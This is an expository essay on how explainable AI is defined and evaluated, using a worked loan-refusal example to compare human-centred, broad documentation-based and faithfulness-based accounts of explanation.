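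Compared with the average applicant, our loan applicant's debt lowered the score the most, but the short time at the address is the most unusual thing about them. If we divide each difference from the average by how much that figure typically varies, using the spreads from the counterfactual example, we get 0.7 for income, 1.0 for debt and 1.5 for years at the address. Someone who explained the refusal as people explain accidents might therefore mention the address first.

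Another of Miller's criteria, whether the person could control the cause, favours debt. In one experiment, participants read about Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious; she died. When asked what they would undo, they overwhelmingly chose his decision to stop at a bar over delays he couldn't control, such as traffic. Our applicant can pay off debt but can't make the years pass faster. So the finding that people select causes is solid, but the bank can't tell from it which cause to select.

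Causes matter more to people than probabilities do. If a student asks why they got 50 per cent in an exam, it doesn't help to hear that most students got about 50. Miller says a statistical pattern is unsatisfying unless someone also explains it. This is consistent with the German consumer's question about what a home has to do with finances.

Likelihood still matters in Miller's account. Tania Lombrozo described to people a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Without information about how common the diseases were, people chose the single disease. When they learned that the combination was more likely, many still chose the single disease, but the preference was weaker.

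Finally, explanations are social, in that one person decides what to tell another by guessing what they already know. Suppose the applicant hears that their debt was too high and asks where the figure of 30 per cent came from. The bank says it came from a credit record, and the applicant finds that the record still lists a car loan they repaid in spring. Without that loan, debt is 22 per cent and the score is 0.2, so the bank should have approved the application. A letter with one correct explanation of the formula would not have uncovered the mistake.

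### Evidence about people explaining people

Much of this research concerns how people explain human behaviour. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about. Viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller takes this as clear evidence that people apply such concepts to artificial objects. He agrees with Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that people will therefore expect AI systems to explain themselves as people do.

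That conclusion seems too strong for a credit score. The film shows that people can see intentions in moving shapes, but an applicant needn't see any in a weighted sum. Explanations in terms of goals better fit Miller's example of a search-and-rescue robot, which may leave a building because it needs to refuel. With the loan, the intentions belong to the bank's staff, who chose what to count. The campaigner who asks why the formula includes the address is asking about those intentions.

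Human explanations also mix causes with blame. In another study that Miller reports, a department's assistants may take pens but its professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and the pens run out. Participants rated the professor as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage as the assistant. Similarly, if a bank's model took off the same number of points for a missed payment and for a recent move, people would probably name the missed payment as the reason for the low score, because it broke a rule. An explanation that copied this habit would sound natural but would hide the fact that the model treats the two equally.

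The evidence for contrast depends less on studies of how people explain human behaviour. In an eye-tracking study, people judging whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate looked along the path the second ball would have taken without the collision. In a study of robot categories, people who had to explain why a robot belonged to a category picked out the features that distinguished it, while people who only described the robots mentioned more features overall. Designers can therefore rely on contrast more confidently than on the rules about intention, control and blame.

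### What colleagues did with the score

A loan officer who sees a score of −0.6 also needs to know whether to follow it. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) argue that the answer often lies outside the model. They propose social transparency, which means showing users who did what with the system's earlier outputs, when and why. The loan officer might learn that in March a colleague approved a customer with the same score because the customer's car loan was about to end, and that the customer has paid on time since.

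The four items came from workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. The researchers then interviewed 29 people who used or built AI systems in sales, cybersecurity, health care and other fields. Each played a salesperson who had to set a price for a client. They first saw an AI tool's recommendation of $100 and the factors behind it, then chose a price and said how confident they were in it. Next, they saw how three colleagues had handled earlier recommendations. One of them, a director, had sold below cost to keep a customer.

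| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident. They ranked what colleagues had done and why as more important than who did it or when. One security analyst said that people's reasoning can be opaque too.

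The records clearly changed people's decisions, but the study can't show that the new decisions were better, because there was no correct price and no comparison group. Ehsan and colleagues call their findings formative, not evaluative. The prices also became much more alike. Participants may have learned something about the client that the model didn't know, or they may have copied the director. Some of them raised the risk of groupthink themselves, along with loss of privacy and too much information, and asked why busy colleagues would write the comments.

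It is also debatable whether this explains the AI. The March case helps the officer decide whether to trust the score, but it doesn't explain why the formula produced −0.6. Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and their question is "Why should I accept this recommendation?" Someone who asks why the model made the recommendation will need a different answer. The broader question has a practical advantage. As *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out, an organisation can add social transparency without changing the model, even if the model is a black box.

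### An exchange between two parties

If an explanation is an answer, whether it succeeds depends partly on who receives it. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) ask what an explanation is for, whom it is for and what the system can report about itself. Like Beaudouin and colleagues, they use a self-driving car to show how much people's needs differ. After the car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian, the developer wants to know how it interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it did so to save a life, and a court wants to know which rules led to the damage and who is responsible.

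Other HCI researchers treat the recipient as a participant. In *Explanation as a social practice* (2021), the explainer monitors how much the recipient has understood and adjusts, guided by the recipient's cues. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* adds that people want to customise and contest explanations. On this view, the bank can't finish explaining the refusal until the applicant has responded.

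Existing systems often don't allow such an exchange. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles that reported 121 user studies. Of the 85 articles that described the design of their explanations, 44 used interactive explanations and 42 used fixed ones, such as screenshots or prepared text; one used both. Participants who didn't understand a fixed explanation had no way to get a different one from the system.

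Only 34 of the 121 studies reported how much participants knew about AI, which is a serious gap if an explanation's success depends on who receives it. A bank can learn little from a finding that people understood an explanation of a loan model if it doesn't know whether those people were data scientists. According to Zhang and colleagues, definitions have a similar weakness because they mostly refer to a generic "user" or "human". The review recommends that researchers first settle where an explanation is needed, why, for whom, what it includes and how it works, then choose a design and a test to match.

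### Satisfying but false

The main objection to the HCI view is that a person can be satisfied with an explanation that is wrong about the model. If the bank's neural network bases its decision on the applicant's district, an explanation in terms of debt can be clear, relevant and believable but wrong.

Some HCI writing invites the objection that an explanation can convince people without being true. Miller says that if the aim is to win people's trust, it may sometimes be better to give "a less likely explanation that is more convincing". The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI* describes a research programme that generated rationales for an AI system's behaviour and tested whether people found them plausible. Plausibility is worth studying, but a bank could score well on it by making up convincing explanations. Gilpin and colleagues call systems that gain trust without deserving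 it a new "dark pattern", the designers' term for an interface that tricks its users. They also warn that people readily accept weak explanations that have the right form.

HCI researchers can reply that they never meant to drop the requirement that explanations be true. Miller also reports that truth is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. It is true that there was oxygen at the Challenger launch, for example, but that is not a good explanation of the disaster. Todd Kulesza and colleagues tested this by giving people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct they were and how many of the causes they covered. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the best understanding of the system but took more effort. Complete explanations with errors taught people more than correct ones that left a lot out, but also reduced their trust. Kulesza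 and colleagues concluded that explanations should be sound and complete without overwhelming people. The errors were tolerable in a song recommender, where someone who misunderstands the system may only hear a few minutes of music they dislike.

A better reply is that an answer a person can use is different from an answer that satisfies them. If the applicant pays off debt and it doesn't help, the explanation was not usable, however good it seemed at the time. A usable explanation must be true about whatever the person will act on, but it doesn't have to account for everything else in the network. A researcher who only asks people to rate an explanation right after reading it will miss this failure, so the reply works only if researchers also check the explanation against the model or follow what happens to the people who use it.

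Gilpin and colleagues don't fully apply this lesson. Their table of what each audience needs lists high faithfulness for developers and regulators, medium for users, and only low for people affected by a decision, because the aim for that last group is to give them confidence. Low faithfulness might be enough for a patient who wants reassurance about a treatment already under way, but it is wrong for a refused applicant, who may be about to spend their savings because of a one-sentence explanation. That sentence can leave out nearly everything about the network, but the debt limit it gives has to be right.

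### Where HCI researchers disagree

These authors share a starting point but define explanation differently. For Miller, explainable AI is about revealing the causes of a decision, so a colleague's comment from March would count only if it had influenced the score. Ehsan and colleagues include the comment in the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found the same split in the wider literature, where some define explainability by the features that influence an output and others include everything that makes a system more understandable.

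They also disagree about how to find out what a person needs. Gilpin and colleagues assign requirements to roles such as developer, user and regulator. Liao and colleagues doubt that such guidelines are specific enough, because the same person asks different questions at different times. On the day of the refusal, our applicant might ask why they were refused, and a month later ask only what would happen if they paid off a credit card. Roles are easier to work with, since a bank can write one letter for all refused applicants, and they may be a sensible first guess if applicants can then ask for something else.

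The experiments also don't settle whether interaction helps. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) contrasts two studies. In one, by Cheng and colleagues, interactive explanations improved non-experts' comprehension of an algorithm's decisions. In the other, by Liu and colleagues, they made the AI's help seem more useful but improved performance only marginally and may have reinforced people's biases. Pi blames simplified tasks that don't resemble real work. The two results are also compatible, because comprehension and performance are different measures. An applicant could learn from an interactive tool how the formula treats debt and still make a poor choice about which debt to pay off first.

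## Definitions that include data, performance, bias and environmental cost

The campaigner asks about the bank's data, its mistakes and the people who lose out. Under the narrow definition, explainability means making the reasons behind a model's outputs comprehensible, so the bank could explain every refusal without answering these questions. The broad definition covers everything that makes a system understandable, including the answers the campaigner wants.

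### How the definition grew

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, attribute the narrow definition to much of the machine-learning literature and side with a broader one, in which "explainability encompasses everything that makes ML models transparent and understandable". Their examples are information about data and performance, followed by "etc.", and they cite two papers from 2019. Each paper supports part of this definition, but "everything" is much broader than what either supports.

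In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy, Liao and colleagues (2019) present a toolkit of explanation methods and a decision tree for choosing between them. They say that the field lacks a precise definition of explanation, partly because different people need different kinds of explanation, and they don't try to settle on a definition. Their tree has separate branches for explaining a model and explaining data, for instance by picking out a few typical cases that summarise a large dataset. Of the nine toolkits they compare, only theirs could explain data. The tree has no branch for a model's accuracy, and the toolkit's two performance measures score the explanations rather than the model.

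In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) present an interactive tool they built for exploring models. They describe an explanation narrowly, as a collection of features that relates a case to the model's outcome. However, they also list six things such a tool should let people do, based on the literature and interviews with nine machine-learning researchers and practitioners. These include finding similar cases in the data and finding where the model's predictions are uncertain. For example, if a model has learned mostly from older houses worth $100,000 to $300,000, a buyer may want to know whether to trust its estimate of $400,000 for a new one.

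The two papers include information about data, and *Gamut* also includes something close to performance. Liao and her co-authors extended this to "everything" themselves. That may be a sensible generalisation, but the citations don't show that it was already an accepted definition.

Five years later, Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues (2025) quoted the sentence in *XAIxArts Manifesto* and extended it again. The manifesto is a call to action from artists and researchers, who drafted it in the two days after a workshop with 39 participants and revised it after conference visitors stuck notes on a poster of it. According to its introduction, explainability also involves identifying and addressing biases in training data, and explaining the impact of AI on energy consumption, the environment and society. The quoted sentence mentions none of these, though its "etc." might cover them. A bank could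 correct biased data without telling anybody, so addressing a bias also differs from explaining one.

The manifesto's introduction includes energy in the definition, but the manifesto gives no reason for including it, and none of its 18 demands mentions energy or the environment. Several demands concern bias and data, such as asking people for consent before using their data and being open about where data came from. Others call for artist residencies, hackathons and artworks that use an AI system's glitches to show how it works.

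### What the designers at IBM reported

The evidence behind the 2020 definition comes from interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. Liao and colleagues prepared nine categories of question that users might ask. Six, partly adapted from Lim and Dey's types, concern how a model reaches its outputs and what would change them. One of these six covers how far a case could change and still get the same result. For example, the colleague with ten years at one address could let their debt rise from 30 to 40 per cent and still get the loan. The researchers added the other three categories (input, output and performance) because they took a broad view of explainability.

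The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46, such as a request for a summary of an article, because they were specific to one product. The remaining 24 included questions about how a system would change over time, what its technical terms meant and what had happened to other users. Some people also asked why a system used a certain feature at all, as the campaigner does about the address.

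About two thirds of the products (68.8 per cent) described their data or algorithm, while 37.5 per cent explained individual decisions. The paper doesn't give the number of products, but these percentages would fit 11 and 6 out of 16. The designers often ranked understanding a particular decision as a top priority, but many products didn't offer that kind of explanation.

Performance, however, repeatedly came last, which surprised the researchers. Many designers hesitated to show accuracy figures, because people without training find them hard to interpret and a model may do worse in real use than in tests. One said that users would have to check the results anyway. The designers thought it would be more useful to tell people what kinds of mistake to expect. Doctors looking for tumours, for instance, accept many false alarms because missing a tumour is much worse.

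The study is good evidence that designers hear a wide range of questions, but weaker evidence about what users want. The researchers spoke to designers, not users, all of the designers worked for one company, and most of the products supported important decisions, where people probably want more explanation than usual. The study also cannot show that the broad definition is correct, because the researchers decided in advance to count questions about data and performance as questions about explainability.

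Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues later tested the list with users in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023). They watched 12 art historians search museum collections with an image-recognition tool for about 25 minutes each, thinking aloud, and compared the historians' comments with the 49 questions on the list. The team added 11 questions, including who was responsible for the system, how many images it could recommend and what a particular button did.

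The art historians weren't prompted to ask for explanations, which makes their questions more convincing than ones designers remember. But it is doubtful that all of them belong under explainability. The researchers argue persuasively that usability is an essential part of what users need. But if that makes button labels part of explainable AI, the field includes most of interface design.

### Six kinds of explanation from a regulator

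The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), divides explanations into six types in *What goes into an explanation?*, its guidance for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. A bank could apply all six to the refused loan.

| Type | What the bank could tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Debt took off 3.0 points, and income and address added only 2.4 |
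| Responsibility | Which team manages the formula, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which figures the bank used, and where it got them |
| Fairness | Whether similar applicants of another ethnicity or gender got the same result |
| Safety and performance | How accurate the scores are, and how the bank tests them |
| Impact | What the refusal means for the applicant, and how the bank monitors wider effects |

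The ICO describes only the rationale as the "why" of a decision. It describes data as the "what" and responsibility as the "who". The ICO can call all six types explanations because it starts from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the "details or reasons" that make something clear. A telephone number for complaints is a detail that may make the applicant's position clearer, even though it is not a reason.

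Each type also has an outcome-based part, which is about a particular decision, and a process-based part, which shows that the organisation designed and ran its system responsibly. The process-based part is closer to justification than to explanation. A bank might test its formula carefully, train its staff well and consult the public, and the applicant could read about all of it without learning that debt was the problem. In the guidance, the purpose of such information is often to reassure people, which a bank can do without giving a reason for its decision.

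The ICO doesn't expect every applicant to receive all six types, and lets organisations choose which to give based on the decision and the audience. Its list is broad, but narrower than the manifesto's. The "impact" type covers effects on individuals and society but doesn't mention energy.

### Broad definitions in machine learning

Some statisticians and engineers also use broad definitions, as do designers, artists and regulators. For example, Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), who are mainly interested in scientific discovery, define interpretable machine learning in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* as using machine learning "to generate human-understandable insights into data, the learned model, or the model output". One of their examples is a study from 2000 that grouped breast cancers by the activity of their genes and found distinct subtypes. The method had no outcome to predict,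 and therefore no decision to explain, but it helped researchers understand cancer.

Allen and her co-authors therefore include data for a different reason from Liao's team. An IBM customer asks about training data to judge a model, whereas a biologist uses a model to learn about the data. The bank could tell the applicant which old loans it had used to set the weights, or sort those loans into groups and discover that people who move for a new job repay unusually well. Both would provide information about data, but only the first would help anyone understand the formula. The people in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues who wanted to understand patterns in data presumably had a goal closer to the biologist's.

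Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, want explanations of every stage of building and using a model. Their framework has six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality and the channel through which people receive the explanations. They object that most existing methods explain only the output. An engineer may consider a ranked list of influential variables transparent, while the person who has to act on it still wonders whether the data can be trusted and what would happen if one of the variables changed.

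They provide 112 questions to cover all this, more than twice as many as the 49 that Sipos's team started from. Yet they keep the narrow definition of XAI, as research that explains a model's predictions, and call their own broader project "holistic" XAI. Separate definitions let readers tell which of the two a system offers, whereas the sentence from 2020 uses a single word for both.

### Where the data came from

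Data provenance is a record of where data came from and what people have done to it since. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 95 publications on the subject, focusing on large language models. Organisations usually store provenance as notes attached to the data, which they have to keep as they go along. A trained model stores what it has learned as numbers, with no links back to the texts it learned from. One public collection of web text for training contains up to 15 trillion tokens, and the leading developers keep their sources secret, so outsiders often can't reconstruct the provenance later.

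The applicant has already benefited from provenance once, by asking where the bank got its figure for debt and finding a car loan that no longer existed. Even if the debt really were 30 per cent, there could still be a mistake in the data behind the formula. Perhaps the bank's staff used to mark customers as non-payers whenever a letter came back from an old address. People who had moved would then look like bad risks, and a program that fitted the weights to these records would favour people who had stayed at the same address.

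Suppose the bank corrects the records, fits the formula again and finds that years at an address make no difference. If the other weights stay the same, it can replace the address term with a constant of 1.0, which keeps the average applicant's score at 1.5:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 1.0

Our applicant now scores 2.0 − 3.0 + 1.0 = 0, and the bank approves the loan. The returned letters therefore help explain the original refusal. They meet Woodward's condition, because correcting them would have changed the result. But nobody could have found them by studying the old formula, however faithful the method.

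This example is the best argument for a broad definition, but explaining the refusal took more than a record of data sources. "We set the weights using loans from 2010 to 2020" would accurately describe where the data came from, but it would not answer any question about why the bank refused. The bank had to find the mistake and work out what difference it made.

*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Polat and colleagues, 2025) contrasts feature-based explanations with trace-based ones, which describe how a whole system arrived at a result, including its data and how people prepared them. The researchers acknowledge that raw provenance is usually too detailed to help, and built a chatbot that answers questions about it. In one example, a simulated user asks how the system defined "Oscar-winning actor". The chatbot replies that the system learned from examples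 such as Meryl Streep, who has won an Oscar, and Harrison Ford, who has not.

The team tested the chatbot with six simulated users, and a language model marked the conversations out of five. Average marks ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness and from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. No people took part, so the test can't show whether talking to the chatbot would help anyone understand a system better.

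### How often the model is wrong

Performance is how well a model does its job. Developers usually measure it on cases they kept out of training. This is harder for a bank, which never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Exceptions might give some idea of how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose loan officers overruled the formula for 100 people with scores near −0.6, and 90 of them repaid. The officers probably chose the most promising cases, so the repayment rate among everyone with similar scores may be lower. Even so, our applicant learns that a score of −0.6 is far from proof that they would default, which is useful when asking for a human review, though it doesn't tell them why they scored −0.6.

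This performance figure can still explain where the bank sets its cutoff, though not why a particular applicant falls above or below it. If the bank loses money whenever more than 5 in 100 customers fail to repay, then 10 in 100 is too many, so it refuses people with such scores. An applicant who had assumed that the bank thought them likely to default would now understand that it refuses many people who would probably have repaid.

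Such figures are easy to confuse. The ICO gives "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives" as an example of what an organisation might tell people about accuracy. Precision is the share of a model's positive results that are correct, so maximising it reduces false positives. It often increases false negatives, because a model can become more precise by flagging only the most obvious cases. That a regulator made this mistake in its guidance supports the IBM designers' doubt that most users would get much out of these figures.

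### Who is worse off

Bias here means a systematic disadvantage for some group of people. One way to look for it is to change a person's group and see whether the decision changes. The ICO suggests this test for ethnicity and gender. The loan formula would pass because it uses neither.

Another way is to compare the average scores of whole groups. Suppose renters and homeowners have the same incomes and debts on average, but renters have been at their address for 3 years and homeowners for 8. Renters will score 1.0 lower on average, even though the formula doesn't include whether someone rents. If our applicant is a renter, they now know that other people share their problem. They may have grounds for a complaint, especially if renters are more likely to belong to a legally protected group.

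However, "the formula is biased against renters" doesn't explain the refusal. The gap between the groups also needs explaining, and the address term explains it. Someone who only heard about the gap would know that renters do worse, but not that a renter with ten years at the same address is at no disadvantage.

To judge whether the gap is unfair, the campaigner would also want to know whether renters really repay less often or only seem to because of the returned letters. Hohensinner and colleagues similarly argue that good provenance would let researchers tell whether a language model's bias came from its data or from its design or training. Comparing outcomes can't show this, because the gap looks the same in both cases.

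### What the model consumes

Energy figures depend on what the company decides to count. In August 2025 Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. The figure covered idle machines and overheads such as cooling, but not training. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. A month earlier, the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle estimate for its Large 2 model that put emissions from training and 18 months of use at 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A customer can't use these figures to decide which company's model is cleaner, because Google's measures electricity per prompt and Mistral's measures total emissions, including those from training.

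The loan formula needs three multiplications and uses almost no electricity. A bank that used a language model to read every application would use far more, and the campaigner might reasonably object. But knowing how much electricity the bank used would not help the applicant understand the refusal. If the bank moved the formula to a computer that used half as much power, the score would still be −0.6.

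Energy use could help answer a different question, such as why the bank uses this model and not another. Suppose the bank had replaced a large network with a smaller one to save electricity, and the smaller one gave worse scores to people with unusual work histories. Wanting to save electricity would then be part of the reason some of those people were refused. Even then, they would need to know about the replacement, which they could not learn from a figure in watt-hours.

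Explanations use energy too, as Sarkar (2022) points out in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* The exact Shapley calculation for the loan considers eight groups of inputs. With 20 inputs there would be more than a million, which is why practical methods take shortcuts. Sarkar gives no figures for this energy use and accepts that the benefits may well justify it. Under the manifesto's definition, though, a bank that explained more decisions in more detail would also have to account for the extra energy those explanations used.

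### Explanation or documentation

The simplest argument for the broad definition is that people ask about all these things. The IBM interviews and the art historians support it, and so does *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* by Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), who held nine workshops with 43 software engineers about AI tools that write code. They identified 11 categories of things the engineers wanted to understand, and they argue that explainability should include any means of helping users understand a system better. They propose four explanation features, including documentation.

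This argument shows that people need the information, but not that all of it is explanation. Applicants also ask when the branch opens, and the answer is useful without being an explanation. Defenders of the broad view could reply that we explain many things besides why something happened, including what a word means and how a bank collects its data. That is fair, so supporters of the narrow definition can't appeal to ordinary English. But if every helpful answer is an explanation, we learn very little from being told that a system provides explanations.

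A stronger argument is that many of the causes of a model's output lie outside the model. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its training data to explaining a river's course by the motion of its water while ignoring the valley. His example is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images that thousands of researchers have used. For years it included photographs of real people with labels such as "loser". If a model trained on ImageNet labelled someone a "loser", a feature attribution could show which parts of the photograph led to that label. But to explain why the model could output that label at all, we have to know that somebody put it in the data.

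The argument from causes is better partly because it excludes some information. The returned letters qualify, since the applicant would have got the loan without them. So does the bank's limit on losses, if the question is why the bank draws the line at 0. The name of the responsible manager and the electricity bill don't qualify, at least for this refusal. Accountability and the climate may be excellent reasons to publish both, but they would be just as good if the applicant understood the refusal perfectly.

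The main danger of the broad definition is that organisations will supply whatever is easiest. A bank could publish its data sources, error rates, fairness tests and carbon emissions, and truthfully say that it had made its system more understandable, without telling our applicant that a debt of 24 per cent would have been low enough. The IBM figures suggest that this is a realistic worry, since more products described their data or algorithm than explained a decision. General descriptions presumably take less work, because a company can write one for everybody. They would not have been enough for the European court in the Austrian phone case. If a system were scored against the broad definition, a good mark for documentation could also make up for failing to give the reason for a decision.

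The narrow definition is also risky, because a bank that had to explain only what its formula did could give every applicant an exact account of the three terms without ever looking at the records behind them. It would correctly tell our applicant that their short time at the address had counted against them compared with the colleague, but neither the bank nor the applicant would find out about the letters.

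There may also be too much data for anyone to check. Sarkar calculates that fifty people working eight hours a day would need nearly 300 days to check every label in ImageNet, at 30 seconds per image. Nobody will do that for a single complaint. Documentation is most useful in such cases, even if it explains nothing by itself. If the bank had noted at the time that staff counted returned letters as missed payments, someone who suspected a problem with the address term could have confirmed it in an afternoon.

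## The test that each definition implies

A checklist of what the bank has documented is a natural test for the broad definition. Other definitions call for other tests.

| What an explanation should be | Test | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate account of how inputs affect the output | Faithfulness metrics | How well the explanation matches the model's response to changed inputs |
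| An account of the network's working parts | Causal intervention | Whether changing a part has the predicted effect |
| Something that lets a person understand the model | Simulatability | How many of the model's outputs people predict correctly |
| An answer a person can use | Task performance | How much better people do with the explanation than without it |
| An answer that satisfies its recipient | Satisfaction ratings | The average rating |
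| Everything that makes a system understandable | Documentation checklist | The share of items covered |

To apply Hempel and Oppenheim's account, someone only has to check that the score follows from the premises and that the premises are true.

### With people or without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a test should match what the researchers claim to have achieved, and they divide tests into three kinds.

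Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the real task, with the people who do it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, or students use a homework-hint system and then sit a test. The bank would have to study refused applicants or its own loan officers. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations that people have written for the same task. This is a high standard, because a letter from an experienced loan officer might help an applicant more than any of the methods discussed so far.

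In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified version of the task, such as judging imaginary loan applications. This is cheaper, and researchers can recruit more participants and set conditions such as the time allowed for reading.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a formal property that stands in for an explanation's quality, such as the number of inputs it mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best after experiments with people have shown that the property matters. A bank that scored its letters by length would first need evidence that shorter letters help applicants.

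There are also reasons to keep people out of some tests, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects several from the literature. The main one is that people prefer simple explanations close to what they already expected, so a method can score badly in a user study because it describes the model accurately. This makes user studies a poor test of whether an explanation is true, but is no objection to using them to test whether it helps.

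### Twelve properties of one letter

Nauta and colleagues drew twelve properties of a good explanation from earlier work, and they reject the idea that a system is either explainable or not. A bank could check for each property before sending its letter.

| Property | The question for the bank's letter |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Does it describe what the formula really does? |
| Completeness | How much of the formula's behaviour does it cover? |
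| Consistency | Would an identical application get an identical explanation? |
| Continuity | Would someone with debt of 29 per cent get a similar one? |
| Contrastivity | Does it explain why the bank refused instead of approving? |
| Covariate complexity | Are the quantities in it ones the applicant understands? |
| Compactness | How long is it? |
| Composition | Are its format and order clear? |
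| Confidence | Does it include how certain the score or the explanation is? |
| Context | Does it suit this applicant's needs? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already believe about lending? |
| Controllability | Can the applicant question or correct it? |

A bank's refusal letter can meet several of these criteria and still be worthless. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a method that finds the same concept in every input, which makes it perfectly consistent and very compact, but probably wrong. A letter that told every refused applicant "your finances were the problem" would be just as consistent and compact.

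Nauta and colleagues insist on testing correctness and coherence separately. Suppose the bank writes that the applicant lost points for having moved house recently, and a reader finds this absurd. In this case the letter correctly describes an odd formula, but the reader's reaction can't show whether the formula is odd or the letter is wrong about it.

### Checking an explanation against the model

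To test a feature attribution, researchers usually replace some of the inputs and see whether the output changes as the attribution implies. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) turns this into a formula. Let φᵢ be the contribution that the explanation gives to input i, and let S be a group of inputs:

faithfulness = correlation, across groups S, between (sum of φᵢ for i in S) and (f(x) − f(x with the inputs in S replaced))

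A result of 1 means that the contributions rise and fall exactly in line with the real changes. The researcher can't simply remove an input, so they have to decide what to replace it with. Our applicant has a score of −0.6, and if we replace one figure at a time, the new score depends on whose figures we use.

| Figure replaced | With the average applicant's | With the barely approved applicant's |
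|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Debt | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Years at address | 0.0 | −1.0 |

Replacing debt raises the score the most when the replacement figures come from the average applicant, so an explanation that ranks debt first does best on the test. When the figures come from the barely approved applicant, replacing debt does nothing and replacing income raises the score the most, so an explanation that ranks income first does best.

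Our two explanations are sets of Shapley values for income, debt and years. The values are −0.5, −1.0 and −0.6 against the average applicant, and −1.0, 0 and +0.4 against the barely approved one. Each explanation has a faithfulness of exactly 1 on the test that uses its own reference case, and −0.42 on the other test. These scores are the same whether we replace the figures one at a time or in pairs.

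A related test, incremental deletion, replaces inputs in the order the explanation ranks them and counts the replacements needed to change the decision. When the replacement values come from the average applicant, the explanation that ranks debt first needs one replacement and the one that ranks income first needs two. When they come from the barely approved applicant, the explanation that ranks income first needs one and the one that ranks debt first needs three.

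The choice of test matters to lenders in the United States because they must disclose the principal reasons for refusing an application, according to *Interp 9*, the commentary on the credit rules by the consumer finance regulator, the CFPB. The rules don't fix how many reasons lenders must give. Debt would be the principal reason on one test and income on the other.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues proved in *Back to the Baseline* (2025) that the problem arises for any linear model, including our formula. If researchers replace inputs with zero, the best-scoring methods multiply each weight by its input, which gives 2.0, −3.0 and 0.4 for our applicant. If they add random noise instead, the best-scoring methods report the weights alone, which are 0.05, −0.10 and 0.20. Years at the address has the largest of those weights, so a bank could find a test to support whichever of the three inputs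 it wanted to put first.

The same thing happens with large networks. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, and their ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) also varied the replacement colour. One metric ranked the methods similarly with every colour, but for others the correlation between rankings sometimes fell below 0.2.

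Picard and colleagues suggest two requirements for a replacement: it should remove the information in the original input, and it should not produce something the model would never normally see. None of the usual replacements they tested met both. The second requirement is a good reason not to use zeros for the loan, especially if the bank's network gives low scores to people who have never borrowed. A test with zero debt would then measure how the network scores an unusual customer. The average applicant and the barely approved one are both realistic, so neither requirement helps us choose between them, and the choice depends on which comparison the applicant is asking about.

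Even with one reference case, "faithfulness" can refer to several calculations. Sarpong and Commey distinguish comprehensiveness, the drop in the output after removing the top inputs, from sufficiency, the drop when only the top inputs remain. If the explanation is only "debt" and the reference is the average applicant, replacing the applicant's debt with the average changes the decision, so debt mattered. But if we keep the applicant's debt of 30 and replace the other two figures, the score is 0.5 and the bank approves. High debt therefore would not have caused the refusal without the lower income or the shorter time at the address.

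Some researchers also call an explanation faithful if the contributions add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores. Shapley values always do, so passing this test is no evidence that the reference case was sensible.

One run of the model with the changed figure is enough to check a counterfactual. To check a simple model that imitates a complicated one, researchers usually count how often the two agree. The shortened formula, 2.4 − 0.10 × debt, is exact for people with our applicant's income and time at the address. It agrees with the full model on our applicant, the average applicant and the imaginary person with zeros for everything. It wrongly refuses the barely approved applicant and the colleague with ten years at one address. Its agreement is therefore 60 per cent across these five people and 100 per cent within the group it was meant for. A bank that reported only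 one of those figures would have to say which people the figure covered.

Nauta and colleagues call this agreement "fidelity" and warn that it does not establish correctness.

### Changing a part of the program

A researcher can't tell by changing the inputs whether the bank's scoring program adds up the formula's terms or adjusts the average applicant's score. One run is enough if the researcher can change the program's running total. The researcher sets the total to 0 after the second step and lets the program finish. A program that adds up the terms then adds 0.4 for the years at the address and ends at 0.4. A program that adjusts the average applicant's score subtracts 0.6, because the applicant has been there for three years less than average, and ends at −0.6.

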